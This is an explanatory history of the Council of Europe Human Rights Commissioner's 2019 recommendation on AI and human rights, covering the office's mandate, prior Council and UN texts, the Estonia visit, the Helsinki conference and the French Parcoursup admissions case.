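# How the Council of Europe Commissioner's "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence" recommendation came about, 2018–2019

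## Who issued the recommendation, and what was Europe already doing about AI?

Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published the recommendation "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights" on 14 May 2019. It sets out steps national authorities can take in ten areas to use artificial intelligence (AI) while preventing or reducing harm to people's rights. The Council of Europe's press release of the same day, *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), lists these areas. Mijatović addressed the recommendation to the organisation's 47 member states, which had no legal duty to follow it.

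The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union (EU), which had 28 members at the time and can pass laws that apply directly inside them. The Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, above all the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all its members. The two organisations are easy to confuse. Biometric Update's *European Commissioner calls for strict regulation of facial recognition*, a trade-press report on the recommendation, gave Mijatović the title of a member of the EU's executive.

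### The Commissioner's office

The Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body in which the member states' governments sit, created the Commissioner's office on 7 May 1999 by adopting Resolution (99) 50 (Council of Europe, 1999) in Budapest. Finland is usually credited with the idea, but the resolution names no sponsor and refers only to decisions that heads of state and government made at a summit in Strasbourg in October 1997.

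Under Article 1, the Commissioner is a "non-judicial institution" that promotes education in, awareness of and respect for human rights. The Commissioner may not take up individual complaints and must keep out of the work of the bodies that supervise the Convention and the other human rights treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of delegates from national parliaments, had asked the ministers to let the Commissioner deal with individual cases in exceptional circumstances, but the adopted text allows no exceptions.

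Mijatović issued the recommendation under Articles 3 and 8. Article 3 lists the Commissioner's tasks, which include advising on how to protect human rights and prevent violations, and identifying possible shortcomings in member states' law and practice. The Commissioner may help states remedy those shortcomings, but only "with their agreement". Article 8 allows the Commissioner to issue recommendations, opinions and reports. Neither article limits the Commissioner to a fixed list of subjects, and Article 5 lets the Commissioner act on any relevant information, whether it comes from governments, ombudsmen, private individuals or organisations. A Commissioner can therefore write about AI without a request from the ministers or a vote.

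Article 2 requires the Commissioner to work independently and impartially, and the appointment rules help protect that independence. The Parliamentary Assembly elects the Commissioner from three candidates put forward by the Committee of Ministers, for a single six-year term. Governments therefore influence the choice, and the Council of Europe funds the office, but nobody can offer the Commissioner a second term as a reward for good behaviour. The Commissioner must consider the ministers' and the Assembly's views on the office's activities.

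The resolution does not let the Commissioner give a state orders or penalise it for refusing. She has to rely on persuasion, backed by publicity and direct access to governments. *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2019* (Mijatović, 2019) describes typical activities from the first months of that year: visits to Hungary and Poland, a mission to Paris over the "yellow vests" protests, and published letters to ministers. Mijatović urged Hungary to stop detaining asylum seekers in its transit zones, and France to suspend the use of rubber bullet launchers in policing demonstrations. Neither government had to comply with her requests, but both were bound by the treaties on which she relied. Similarly, the recommendation on AI creates no obligations of its own, but it is partly an interpretation of obligations that states already have.

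The Committee of Ministers also issues recommendations, under Article 15.b of the organisation's Statute. These do not bind states either, but governments have agreed to them, and the Committee can ask governments to report on what they have done about them. In the same period, a committee of experts was preparing one on algorithms, and its draft is the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights* (2018). According to Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers publishes guidelines to prevent human rights violations*, the ministers issued the final version only in April 2020, almost eleven months after Mijatović's recommendation. Her text was quicker because no government had to approve it, but this also meant that no government had committed itself to it. The Committee of Ministers can also adopt a declaration, which carries less weight than a recommendation and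 mostly serves to put a shared concern on record. Binding obligations come from conventions and apply only to the states that ratify them.

### The texts it builds on

The recommendation names five earlier non-binding texts as its foundations, four from within the Council of Europe and one from the United Nations (UN).

The broadest of them is the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights*, a study of automated data processing published in March 2018. The Committee of Ministers had asked for it, and thirteen experts on internet intermediaries prepared it, among them law professors and officials from several governments. Benjamin Wagner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was the rapporteur. The study is expert opinion and does not necessarily reflect the Council of Europe's official policy. The experts' main demand was that public authorities carry out human rights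 impact assessments (structured reviews of how a system may affect people's rights) before using algorithmic decision-making in any area of public administration. They also wanted audits, certification, and redress for people harmed by such decisions.

They argue for checking systems in advance because responsibility is hard to assign after harm occurs. A developer may not know what a tool will end up doing, and the agency that buys it may not understand how it works, so it is often unclear who had enough control to answer for the harm. Having an official formally make the final decision does not solve this, because the official may lack the time, context or skills to do more than approve what the algorithm has prepared.

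David Kaye (2018), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, made similar demands from a narrower starting point. Kaye was the UN's Special Rapporteur on free expression, an independent expert whose reports advise states without binding them. This report to the General Assembly, dated 29 August 2018, deals with search results, newsfeeds, targeted advertising and the automatic removal of posts. In one example, an Instagram filter treated the word "Mexican" as a slur because the data behind it associated the word with "illegal". Kaye wanted public consultation and an impact assessment before any public body buys or deploys an AI system, and regular audits by outside experts afterwards. Companies objected that audits would expose their proprietary technology. Kaye accepted that this concern might be well founded but suggested ways to address it, such as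 giving the algorithm in confidence to an expert third party. He also argued that if a vendor refuses to explain a system to a public agency, the agency cannot meet its own duty to account for its decisions.

The three remaining texts appeared within about ten weeks of one another, in the winter before the recommendation, and each covers a narrower field. In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body despite its name, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. According to CEPEJ's (2018) presentation note, the charter's five principles concern fundamental rights, non-discrimination, the quality and security of data, transparency, and the user's control over the tool. Control means, for instance, that a judge can review the decisions and data behind a result and depart from it in the case at hand. CEPEJ supported the responsible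 use of AI in the courts, and claimed no more for its principles than a hope that they would become a "concrete reference point" for courts, lawyers and politicians.

Guidelines on AI and data protection followed on 28 January 2019, written by the committee that advises on Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The treaty binds the states that have joined it, but the guidelines are only advice. According to the Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, they are meant to help policy makers, developers, manufacturers and service providers ensure that AI applications do not undermine the right to data protection.

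The fifth text has the most political weight because governments adopted it. In the Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019), dated 13 February, the ministers warned that machine learning can influence people's emotions and thoughts as well as predict their choices. They encouraged states to consider protections for data that go beyond privacy law, and to hold public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and manipulation begins. As a partial answer, they said manipulation may take the form of influence that is subliminal, exploits a person's vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the independence of the person's decisions. They wanted states to have effective legal guarantees against such influence. The ministers used the verb "encourages" for these requests and set no deadline.

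### Voluntary ethics or human rights law

CEPEJ called its charter "ethical", although its first principle is respect for rights that the Convention already protects. The label was contentious by then. Companies, professional associations and governments were producing ethical codes for AI, and human rights lawyers had begun to ask whether the codes supplemented the law or were a way of avoiding it.

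The most prominent code in Europe came from the EU. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, five weeks before the recommendation. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the group's position that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Seven requirements follow from this, including accountability for AI systems and their outcomes. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the guidelines also contain an assessment list for AI developers and deployers, which the Commission planned to test in the summer of 2019. FERMA, a European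 federation of risk managers that had commented on the draft, welcomed the final guidelines and noted that they were not legally binding but could shape later EU legislation.

There is a serious case for beginning with codes of this kind, and critics of self-regulation made much of it themselves. The Council of Europe study acknowledged that far too little information was available for well-founded decisions. It argued that regulators might not yet know enough to write sound standards, so measures to promote transparency and accountability were better first steps than direct regulation. Kaye was wary of a comprehensive AI law because the field changes so fast that legislators might make up for missing detail with rules that are too strict or too loose. A professional code can also influence an engineer's choice of training data, whereas existing law tends to deal with an algorithm's output,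 such as defamatory text. And human rights law has no ready answer to some questions, such as whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash.

Human rights organisations replied that much of the necessary law already existed. Their main statement was the Toronto Declaration, on discrimination by machine learning systems, which Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now prepared and launched on 16 May 2018 at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed it by then, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). It is a civil society document without legal force. The full text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, demands that states prevent such discrimination, including through binding laws, and that they keep systems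 nobody can scrutinise out of high-risk uses. The Toronto Declaration argues that human rights law suits a borderless technology because it applies everywhere, and that it provides ways to hold governments and companies to account. Unlike a voluntary code, human rights law also gives people a right to a remedy when an algorithm wrongly denies them a benefit.

Kaye took the same side, though he saw a use for ethics in working through particular problems. He wrote that ethics was "not a replacement for human rights", because human rights bind every state by law. He thought the private sector's focus on ethics often implied resistance to regulation based on human rights. The Council of Europe's experts had voiced the same suspicion more cautiously, writing that the popularity of the word "ethics" might point to a "tactical move" by some actors. The two observations are not really independent,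 because Kaye's reference for the point is an essay by Wagner, the rapporteur of the Council of Europe study. Neither passage names a company that had behaved in this way, so the charge is best read as a plausible guess about incentives. Kaye had firmer evidence that rights were dropping out of the discussion. He noted that a 200-page report on AI by a British House of Lords committee did not mention human rights once.

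The legal case is weakest against private companies. Human rights treaties bind states, while companies have only a responsibility to respect rights, under UN principles that are not themselves law. Making that responsibility enforceable requires national legislation, which is why the Toronto Declaration asked for binding laws. This also creates some tension in Kaye's position, since he was cautious about a general AI law but wanted schemes that would require businesses to undergo assessments and audits. To resolve it, he proposed applying existing data protection law and regulating sector by sector. A right to a remedy also helps only those who know that an algorithm has affected them, and Kaye conceded that with online information people almost never do. Impact assessments and audits are attractive partly because they do not depend on anyone complaining.

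The two camps agreed on much of the substance. The EU group put lawfulness first on its list, and Kaye wanted ethical codes to help apply human rights to specific cases. They still disagreed about what should happen when a company or ministry declines to comply.

In *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*, a text of 26 February 2019, Mijatović (2019) wrote that the "existing human rights framework must apply" to AI. In May the Council of Europe press release placed the recommendation within the "universal, binding and actionable" framework of international human rights. The second paragraph of the Toronto Declaration, published a year earlier, uses the same three adjectives in the same order. Most likely, someone in the Commissioner's office knew the declaration, although a phrase this short may have been in common use among human rights lawyers.

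## Why did a new Commissioner take up AI in 2018?

Dunja Mijatović became Commissioner on 3 April 2018, ten weeks after the Parliamentary Assembly elected her. She came from Bosnia and Herzegovina, had worked in media regulation and media freedom, and was the first woman in the post. In *Dunja Mijatovic begins term as human rights commissioner of Council of Europe*, Leblanc (2018) reported that she summed up her priorities as "implementation", meaning that states should carry out existing norms and treaties. Leblanc did not quote her on AI.

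Mijatović addressed technology early in her term, giving the keynote at a Berlin event on technology and human rights on 16 April. Her predecessor, Nils Muižnieks, had also spoken on the subject in February, when he criticised surveillance laws at a meeting on internet policy and warned against leaving the censorship of online speech to private companies. *Annual Activity Report 2018* (Mijatović, 2019) records both events. Mijatović's background made AI a natural next subject, though this is an inference. In July she gave her own reason, that AI "touches on many aspects of my mandate" because it can harm many different rights. She could also draw on the study of algorithms that the Council of Europe had published in March.

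### The visit to Estonia

Mijatović visited Estonia from 11 to 15 June 2018 to examine the rights of women and older people and to assess the country's human rights bodies. AI was not one of her stated themes, but Estonia was a likely place for it to come up. Its government and parliament worked without paper, and its citizens had been able to vote online since 2005.

On 14 June Mijatović met the prime minister, Jüri Ratas. The Government of Estonia's *Ratas at the meeting with the Commissioner for Human Rights* (2018) lists AI as the last topic, after care for the elderly, violence against women and the gender pay gap. Ratas said that Estonia was among the first countries to study AI and human rights together, and predicted that no technology would have a greater impact in the near future. Mijatović's closing statement the next day, the Council of Europe's *Estonia*, mentions AI once, where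 she asks that human rights guide all policy, including digital projects.

She went further in *Report following her visit to Estonia from 11 to 15 June 2018* (Mijatović, 2018), which came out on 28 September and devotes about two pages to new technologies. Robots, she wrote, could help older people live independently for longer and give them more privacy, for instance when washing. But machines that monitor someone's health collect sensitive data, and machines that watch over people with dementia could restrict their freedom of movement. She also worried about loneliness, citing a study by Age Platform in which some older people said that with the new technology they most missed chatting with the nurse or carer. Mijatović wanted the authorities to judge care robots by what they do for older people, not only by the money they save. She was mostly writing about the future. The closest thing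 to a care robot she described in Estonia was a pilot project in Tallinn with alarm buttons, remote health monitoring and video consultations.

The benefits case was more concrete. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) told Mijatović that, after a reform of support for people with reduced work ability, "machines and algorithms" had automatically reassessed people's ability to work. The national e-health system held incomplete data and too few people were interviewed in person, so some disabled people reportedly lost benefits. She did not name the NGOs or say how many people had lost money. She nevertheless treated the errors as established in her recommendations, urging the authorities to investigate the "errors related to the use of algorithms" and make sure they did not happen again.

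Estonian sources support part of the story. The Unemployment Insurance Fund began assessing people under the new system in July 2016. At the start of that year, 97,459 people were drawing incapacity pensions. The National Audit Office of Estonia found in *State's activity upon preparing for the work ability reform* (2017) that the health information system lacked some of the necessary data and that the rest was of poor quality. The fund had to ask healthcare providers for more information in almost half of all cases. The Estonian Chamber of Disabled People (2018), which represents 48 organisations, wrote that these gaps sometimes led to unfair decisions and were a major reason so many people asked for a new assessment. Its chapter on employment does not mention algorithms.

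The claim that the reassessment was automatic is doubtful. Under the Ministry of Social Affairs' *Methodology for Assessment of Work Ability* (2020), a specially trained doctor gives an opinion on each applicant before the fund decides. The doctor can work from documents alone and sees the applicant only in certain circumstances, such as when the health records contradict one another. That version dates from March 2020, and practice may have been different in 2018. If it was much the same, the main causes were poor records and decisions made from documents alone, and software played a smaller part than the NGOs believed. People could lose benefits wrongly either way, so an investigation made sense, but the case is weak evidence of harm by AI.

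The Government of Estonia (2018) sent Mijatović its comments three days before she published. Officials corrected her poverty figures and her account of a tender for services to victims of violence, but raised no objection to the benefits passage. Their silence does not confirm the passage, although they did dispute much smaller points.

### The comment of 3 July 2018

Mijatović set out her position on AI less than three weeks after leaving Estonia, in the Council of Europe's *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*. This was a Human Rights Comment, a short article in which the Commissioner takes a stand on one theme. She complained that institutions base decisions on AI systems although "there is no transparency, accountability or safeguards" in how the systems work and change. This was too sweeping, because later in the article she listed court rulings and a data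 protection treaty that do provide safeguards. In a February 2019 speech, published as the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019), she softened "no" to "little or no".

Mijatović began with privacy. Apps and social media platforms collect large amounts of personal data, with or without the user's knowledge, and others can use it to profile people and predict their behaviour. People give away details of their health, politics and family life without knowing who will use them or for what purpose. She cited no study or case for these claims.

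On discrimination, she argued that a system fed with human biases will produce biased results, and that AI can then reinforce prejudice by giving it "an appearance of objectivity". The second point is the better one. Someone who would challenge an official's prejudice may accept the same prejudice from a computer, so automation can make discrimination worse even if the machine is no more biased than the official it replaces. She overstated the first point by calling biased results inevitable. If they were, there would be little use in auditing and correcting systems, as the Council of Europe's own experts had recommended in March.

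Her main evidence was that, according to unnamed studies, Google was more likely to show adverts for highly paid jobs to men than to women. This is unequal treatment, but its cause cannot be inferred from this difference alone. Advertisers may have asked to reach men, or Google's system may have learned to favour them, and only the latter would be a biased algorithm in her sense. She also said that a May 2018 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU on rights, highlighted how AI "can amplify discrimination", but this does not establish how often it does so.

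Neither reference is enough to support the Commissioner's broadest claim, that women, ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTI people suffer particularly from biased algorithms. The adverts concern women and another example concerns disabled people, but she gave no example for ethnic minorities or LGBTI people. In the same passage she mentioned the Toronto Declaration by name, so her office knew of it ten months before the press release on the recommendation repeated three of the Declaration's adjectives.

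The example about disabled people is that software used in decisions on healthcare and disability benefits had wrongly excluded people who were entitled to them. This passage cannot be used as a second source for the Estonian case, because Mijatović named no country and the complaint she had heard in Estonia was about benefits, not healthcare. She mentioned Estonia only to say that she had had a "promising discussion" with the prime minister.

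In criminal justice, she thought AI could be "a driver for improvement or an evil force". Police forces and courts were becoming interested in software that predicts crimes or reoffending, and many experts doubted that such models were objective. She pointed to the CEPEJ team then drafting what became the ethical charter for the courts, but did not discuss a particular system or say what the experts had found.

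Her professional background shows most in the passage on online speech. Facebook and YouTube had begun to filter out violent extremist videos, and she welcomed the aim. But she repeated the Council of Europe study's objection that the companies had not disclosed how they decided which videos were clearly illegal. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter is also removing lawful speech. This is a good argument for disclosure, though it does not show that the filters had removed lawful videos. She had similar worries about filters that check uploads for copyright infringement, which were then central to a dispute over a proposed EU directive.

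Mijatović turned last to facial recognition. She accepted that it could help the police find suspected terrorists, but wrote that it could also become "a weapon to control people". She argued that governments could now easily watch someone permanently, and so restrict freedom of assembly, movement and the press as well as privacy. This is the most alarming passage in the comment and the least supported, since she cited no government, system or study.

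Her proposals started from existing law. The European Court of Human Rights had already set limits on surveillance and required states to offer an effective remedy against intrusions into private life, and the Council of Europe had just modernised Convention 108, its data protection treaty. She wrote that states should make sure that the companies designing AI respect human rights, drawing on UN and Council of Europe standards for business and on an earlier report by David Kaye about content regulation. She asked for more transparency, so that people could understand and challenge decisions made with algorithms, but did not specify who should disclose what. She also did not take up the human rights impact assessments that were the main demand of the March study.

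She then called for investment in "AI literacy", meaning teaching all citizens, especially the young, to use AI well and understand its effects on their lives. Finally, she wanted states to equip national human rights structures (ombudspersons, human rights institutions and equality bodies) to deal with new types of discrimination. This suited the limits of her office, since many of these bodies can take up individual complaints and she could not.

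The comment ends by demanding "strict regulations" to keep AI from turning into a modern Frankenstein's monster, but Mijatović did not say what a new rule should forbid. Earlier in the comment, she had recommended applying existing standards, educating the public and cooperating with companies. The demand is better read as a sign of how seriously she took the matter than as a legislative proposal. She stated more clearly that she intended to "focus on AI during my mandate".

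On the same day she published nearly the same text for a wider audience on openDemocracy, as *In the era of artificial intelligence* (2018). She cut the passage on criminal justice, the promise to focus on AI and the mention of the meeting with Ratas, and added an opening about a "happy marriage" between humans and machines. The ending is slightly more forceful, with "we therefore have to adopt strict regulations" replacing a remark that AI requires them. The arguments and examples are otherwise the same.

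### How large a theme was it?

In Helsinki in February 2019, Mijatović described the comment as "one of the first public positions" she had taken as Commissioner. That is fair, since it dates from her fourth month in office, but she had addressed other subjects earlier. By July she had written an article on the safety of journalists that more than 20 news outlets published, sent open letters about migrants to Bosnia and Herzegovina and to Belgium, and issued a comment on internally displaced people. The annual report lists only one outlet for her article on AI, openDemocracy.

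The same report shows that AI was a minor theme in 2018. In the foreword, Mijatović named four topics as the most recurrent in her work: migration, women's rights, the rights of disabled people, and human rights defenders together with the safety of journalists. She mentioned AI there only as an example of the range of issues she covered. The section on AI is four paragraphs long and mostly summarizes the July comment, one of six the report lists for her first nine months (the foreword counts seven). She signed off the report on 1 April 2019, six weeks before the recommendation, and did not emphasize her earlier work on AI even though she had good reason to.

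Readers were more interested than these proportions suggest. The comment was among the three most viewed news items on her website in a year with over 130,000 unique visitors. AI also came up in her other work that autumn. In September she called it a challenge to human rights in a video message to an FRA forum in Vienna, and in October her staff discussed it at a training day on human rights and business. A December round table with human rights defenders covered the risks that AI posed to them.

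On 20 December Mijatović presented her priorities to the Permanent Council of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a separate body that works on security and human rights. AI came last on her list, after migration, the rights of six groups, journalists and human rights defenders. The list covered most of what her office, with 24 permanent posts, could hope to do, so AI's inclusion meant little. A better sign of her intentions came earlier, on 29 November, when she told the Council of Europe's steering committee on media and the information society that she planned to do more on AI and human rights.

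## What happened at the Helsinki conference, and did it lead to the recommendation?

Finland took over the chairmanship of the Committee of Ministers and announced a conference on AI eight days before Mijatović told the steering committee that she planned to do more on the subject. The conference, "Governing the Game Changer", took place at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019, and the recommendation followed eleven weeks later. In a speech on the first morning, Mijatović announced that a document was coming, so it was already planned before any of the panels met. The conference had a clearer effect on what governments did next than on the recommendation.

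### Why Finland chose AI

Finland chairs the Committee of Ministers about once in 20 years, and a chairing state can use its six months to promote subjects it cares about. At the handover on 21 November 2018, Finland's foreign minister, Timo Soini (2018), named three priorities in *Speech by Minister Soini at the Hand over ceremony*: human rights and the rule of law, women's rights and equality, and openness and inclusion. He included AI under human rights as a new issue, alongside familiar ones such as support for the European Court of Human Rights. Many ministries had helped choose the priorities, and Finland had discussed them with civil society that spring, but Soini did not say who had proposed AI.

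The idea predated the handover. The Council of Europe's *Presidency of Finland* page lists a September 2018 interview about AI with a Finnish ambassador, Satu Mattila-Budich. The interview came two months after Mijatović published her comment, but no document connects the two, and Finland had begun preparing its programme before her comment appeared.

Finland gave its reasons a week before the conference, in the Council of Europe's *Human rights should be incorporated into the development of artificial intelligence* (2019). It said that people could use AI for good purposes or to discriminate, that there was still time to influence its development, and that the Council of Europe was a "natural partner" because its work rests on binding agreements. Finland's closing account, the Council of Europe's *Stocktaking of the Finnish Presidency of the Committee of Ministers* (2019), adds that states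 needed to discuss whether the existing ways of protecting human rights were still relevant. It also describes the Council as being in "deep political, economic and institutional crisis". Finland did not give this as a motive, but as a chair trying to hold the organisation together, it must have welcomed a new subject on which the Council could prove useful.

Finland and the Council of Europe organised the conference together. The Finnish ministries of foreign affairs and justice were responsible for it, and the economics ministry advised them. Mijatović's office had held its December round table with human rights defenders in Helsinki and marked its twentieth anniversary with Finland in January. But no conference document lists the office as an organiser, and Mijatović came to Finlandia Hall as a speaker.

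### The programme

The Council of Europe (2019) announced that over 300 experts from governments, international organisations, business, universities, civil society and the media would attend the conference. According to the official brochure, *Governing the Game Changer* (Council of Europe, 2019), Soini, the Council of Europe's Secretary General Thorbjørn Jagland and the French justice minister Nicole Belloubet opened the conference. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, Mijatović and David Kaye then shared 45 minutes to introduce the subject.

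The session on human rights dealt with rights in the European Convention, such as privacy and free expression. Its moderator was Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham and rapporteur for the experts drafting the ministers' recommendation on algorithms. The panel included Michael O'Flaherty, director of the EU's rights agency, Georgia's data protection commissioner Tamar Kaldani, and Oliver Süme, who chaired a German internet industry association. Nani Jansen Reventlow, who directed the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights, was also on the panel. The Commissioner later thanked her for help in preparing the recommendation. The programme puts her and Mijatović in the same hall on the same morning, but it does not show that they began working together there.

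In the afternoon, a second panel, on democracy, discussed elections, equality and discrimination. It included Frederike Kaltheuner of the campaign group Privacy International and officials from UNESCO and the German foreign office. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, also took part. He chaired the EU expert group that would publish its ethics guidelines six weeks later. The next morning's session on the rule of law covered liability, the courts and how people can enforce their rights. Its speakers included Paul Mahoney, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, and Tiina Astola, who headed the European Commission's justice department.

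No large AI developer was on a panel, but Microsoft's head of EU government affairs, John Frank, opened an exhibition where companies and researchers gave short talks. A Russian firm showed a "robot-lawyer" there, and AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, held a session on how public authorities in the EU use them.

The choice of speakers may partly explain the views on regulation expressed at the conference. According to the brochure, speakers who mentioned "soft law" and ethics were highly sceptical of using them in place of binding law, though many thought them a useful complement. The brochure does not give the number of these speakers. The Finnish justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, was more cautious than Kaye about new law. He expected existing law, self-regulation and ethical guidelines to keep technology in line with human rights, and wanted legislators to be ready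 to act in new areas if needed.

### Mijatović's speech

Mijatović began by saying that she could take the state to court if a state official harmed her, but "I cannot sue an algorithm for harming me". She warned that unchecked technology could uproot a system of protection that had taken 70 years to build.

The contrast is somewhat misleading, because a person who cannot sue an algorithm can often sue the authority or company that used it. Bryson made nearly the opposite point at the same conference, arguing that people build AI deliberately and can be held to account for every part of it. In practice, it is hard to discover that a system played a part, and then to prove who made the choice that caused the harm. Mijatović came closer to this problem later in the speech, when she said that the lack of information about these systems made it hard to correct them and establish accountability.

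She had two cases to offer: the complaint about disability benefits she had heard in Estonia, and a newer, much better documented case about Parcoursup, the website French school leavers use to apply for higher education.

### The Parcoursup case

France introduced Parcoursup in early 2018, after a dispute over the previous system, which drew lots when too many people applied for a course. More than 812,000 candidates registered in the first year. In May 2018, the higher education ministry published the core code of the national algorithm. It did not publish how each university's admissions committee assessed applications, and some committees used software to rank candidates before deciding. A March 2018 law kept the committees' deliberations secret. Candidates could ask how a committee had judged them, but only after the procedure was over.

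A senator, the head of the Seine-Saint-Denis council and a group of unions and associations complained to the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman. They feared that these "local algorithms" had sorted thousands of applications, sometimes without anyone reading them properly, and had favoured candidates from prestigious schools.

Jacques Toubon, the Défenseur des droits, asked eight institutions in Paris how they chose candidates, and only half of them answered. In his decision of 18 January 2019, he reported finding no fully automated procedure, but added that most of the universities asked had not supplied the information, so the finding offers little reassurance (Défenseur des droits, 2019). The clearest case of unequal treatment in the decision came from human error. One Paris university admitted that some committees had misunderstood official limits on admitting people from outside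 the area and had set their software to give candidates from all Paris schools a fixed advantage.

The minister, Frédérique Vidal, argued that ending the secrecy of deliberations would reduce the human part in admissions and encourage automated decisions. Toubon replied that a university could publish its criteria and their weights without revealing what a committee thought of any candidate. Toubon's argument is more convincing, since a committee that has settled its criteria in advance can still read every file. He recommended that the ministry make the criteria and weights public before candidates choose their courses. He also warned that favouring or excluding candidates because of where their school is could amount to discrimination. AEF info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019) reported that he released the decision on 21 January, five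 weeks before the Helsinki conference.

Mijatović had discussed the case with the Defender and summarised his recommendations correctly, but she left out that he had found no fully automated procedure. She also spoke of two decisions from January, but the one on disabled candidates is dated 21 December 2018 and dealt largely with the support they should receive. Parcoursup is not an ideal example of AI, because the universities described tools that ranked applications by criteria the committees had set, and nothing in the decision suggests that these tools used machine learning.

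The case is a better example of the role that ombudsmen and similar bodies can play, which is what she said it showed. Toubon's inquiry revealed a setting that no applicant could have seen. The case also weakens the contrast she opened with, because the complainants knew whom to hold responsible but lacked information, which half the institutions declined to give even to the Defender.

Toubon's recommendations had mixed results. In June 2019 France's highest administrative court refused to let student unions see universities' criteria, ruling that only candidates who asked could have them, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. But the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, decided that universities must disclose their criteria and how they use algorithms, according to the Défenseur des droits' *L'accès aux formations du supérieur* (2023). The ministry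 strengthened the duty to publish general criteria in advance, but did not release everything Toubon had asked for. It also hid candidates' names, addresses and ages from the committees, but not their schools. Vidal had told Toubon that she knew of no university course that used the school as a "systematic" criterion. The audit court later found that a fifth of the most oversubscribed non-selective courses had taken applicants' schools into account in 2019, according to the member of parliament Sylvia Pinel in *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*.

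### What she asked of states

Mijatović argued that because states are already obliged to protect everyone's rights, they must also make sure that private companies that design, develop or use AI do not violate human rights standards. She wanted governments to work more firmly with the technology industry and to push companies to assess how their systems affect human rights. She said states should themselves monitor AI systems, act whenever one infringes someone's rights, and strengthen independent oversight. She again called for AI literacy, this time emphasizing schools, and conceded that it might be costly.

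The request for impact assessments was new; her July comment had not mentioned them. She asked for them only from companies, which is odd because both of her cases involved public authorities. Along with the groups she had listed in July, she named older people and the poor among those who suffer most from biased algorithms. She spoke of "increasing evidence" for this but cited none beyond the two cases.

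Towards the end she took a side in the dispute over voluntary codes, saying that "injecting ethics" into the use of AI was not enough. She did not argue the point at length, but the Parcoursup case would have supported it. Toubon could rely on a 2008 law that bans discrimination by place of residence in education, whereas a voluntary code would have given the complainants no comparable right.

Just before this, in the text published by the Council of Europe, Mijatović announced, "I plan to publish a document on AI and human rights". She expected it to appear within months and meant it to guide governments in dealing with AI's many effects. According to the programme, she spoke before the first panel began at 10.30 on the first morning, and the participants adopted their conclusions the following day. She had therefore decided to publish something before the conference could have persuaded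 her to. She did not call it a recommendation, mention ten steps or say how much of it existed. The discussions in Helsinki could still have affected its content.

### The conclusions

On the second day, the three moderators reported on their sessions and the participants adopted twelve conclusions, all within 45 minutes. So many people could hardly have drafted the conclusions in that time, so the organisers probably had most of the text ready. The conclusions offer "guidance" and are not binding.

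The conference's conclusions treat the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention as fully applicable to AI, whatever changes the technology brings, and describe ethical guidelines and self-regulation as "additional tools". They call on the Council of Europe to continue writing recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors. They also call on it to look for gaps in the existing rules and their enforcement, and then assess whether further measures are needed. This wording could satisfy both those who wanted a treaty and those who thought existing law sufficient. In his opening speech, Jagland (2019, *High level Conference*) had raised the possibility of a binding framework convention, but the conclusions do not mention one.

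Several of the other points resemble the Commissioner's, including calls for risk assessments, democratic oversight, remedies for people whose rights may have been violated, and better public understanding of AI. This is weak evidence that the recommendation came from the conclusions, because Mijatović had raised most of these subjects the day before and the Council of Europe's experts had covered much of the same ground in March 2018. It is at least as plausible that she influenced the conclusions. She told the conference that "either we govern the game, or the game will govern us", and the organisers' summary includes almost the same line twice, attributing it to speakers in general. However, the line plays on the conference title, so other speakers may have come up with it independently.

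The twelve conclusions contain no request to the Commissioner. In their summary, the organisers did urge all the Council of Europe's monitoring bodies to play their full part on AI, but the Commissioner had already announced her document.

### The governments' separate path

The conclusions had a much clearer influence on the Committee of Ministers, which met in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, three days after Mijatović published the recommendation. In the Council of Europe's *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019), the ministers agreed to continue "identifying gaps and developing sector specific recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct", which is very close to the last of the conference conclusions. The ministers were acting on proposals in a report by Jagland, which was circulating by 10 April, five weeks before the recommendation came out. On that date Grundmann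 (2019), in *Report by the Secretary General for the Ministerial Session in Helsinki*, pointed the media steering committee to the report's pages on AI. Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, later said that the governments had agreed to start work on a legal framework following the February conference, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019).

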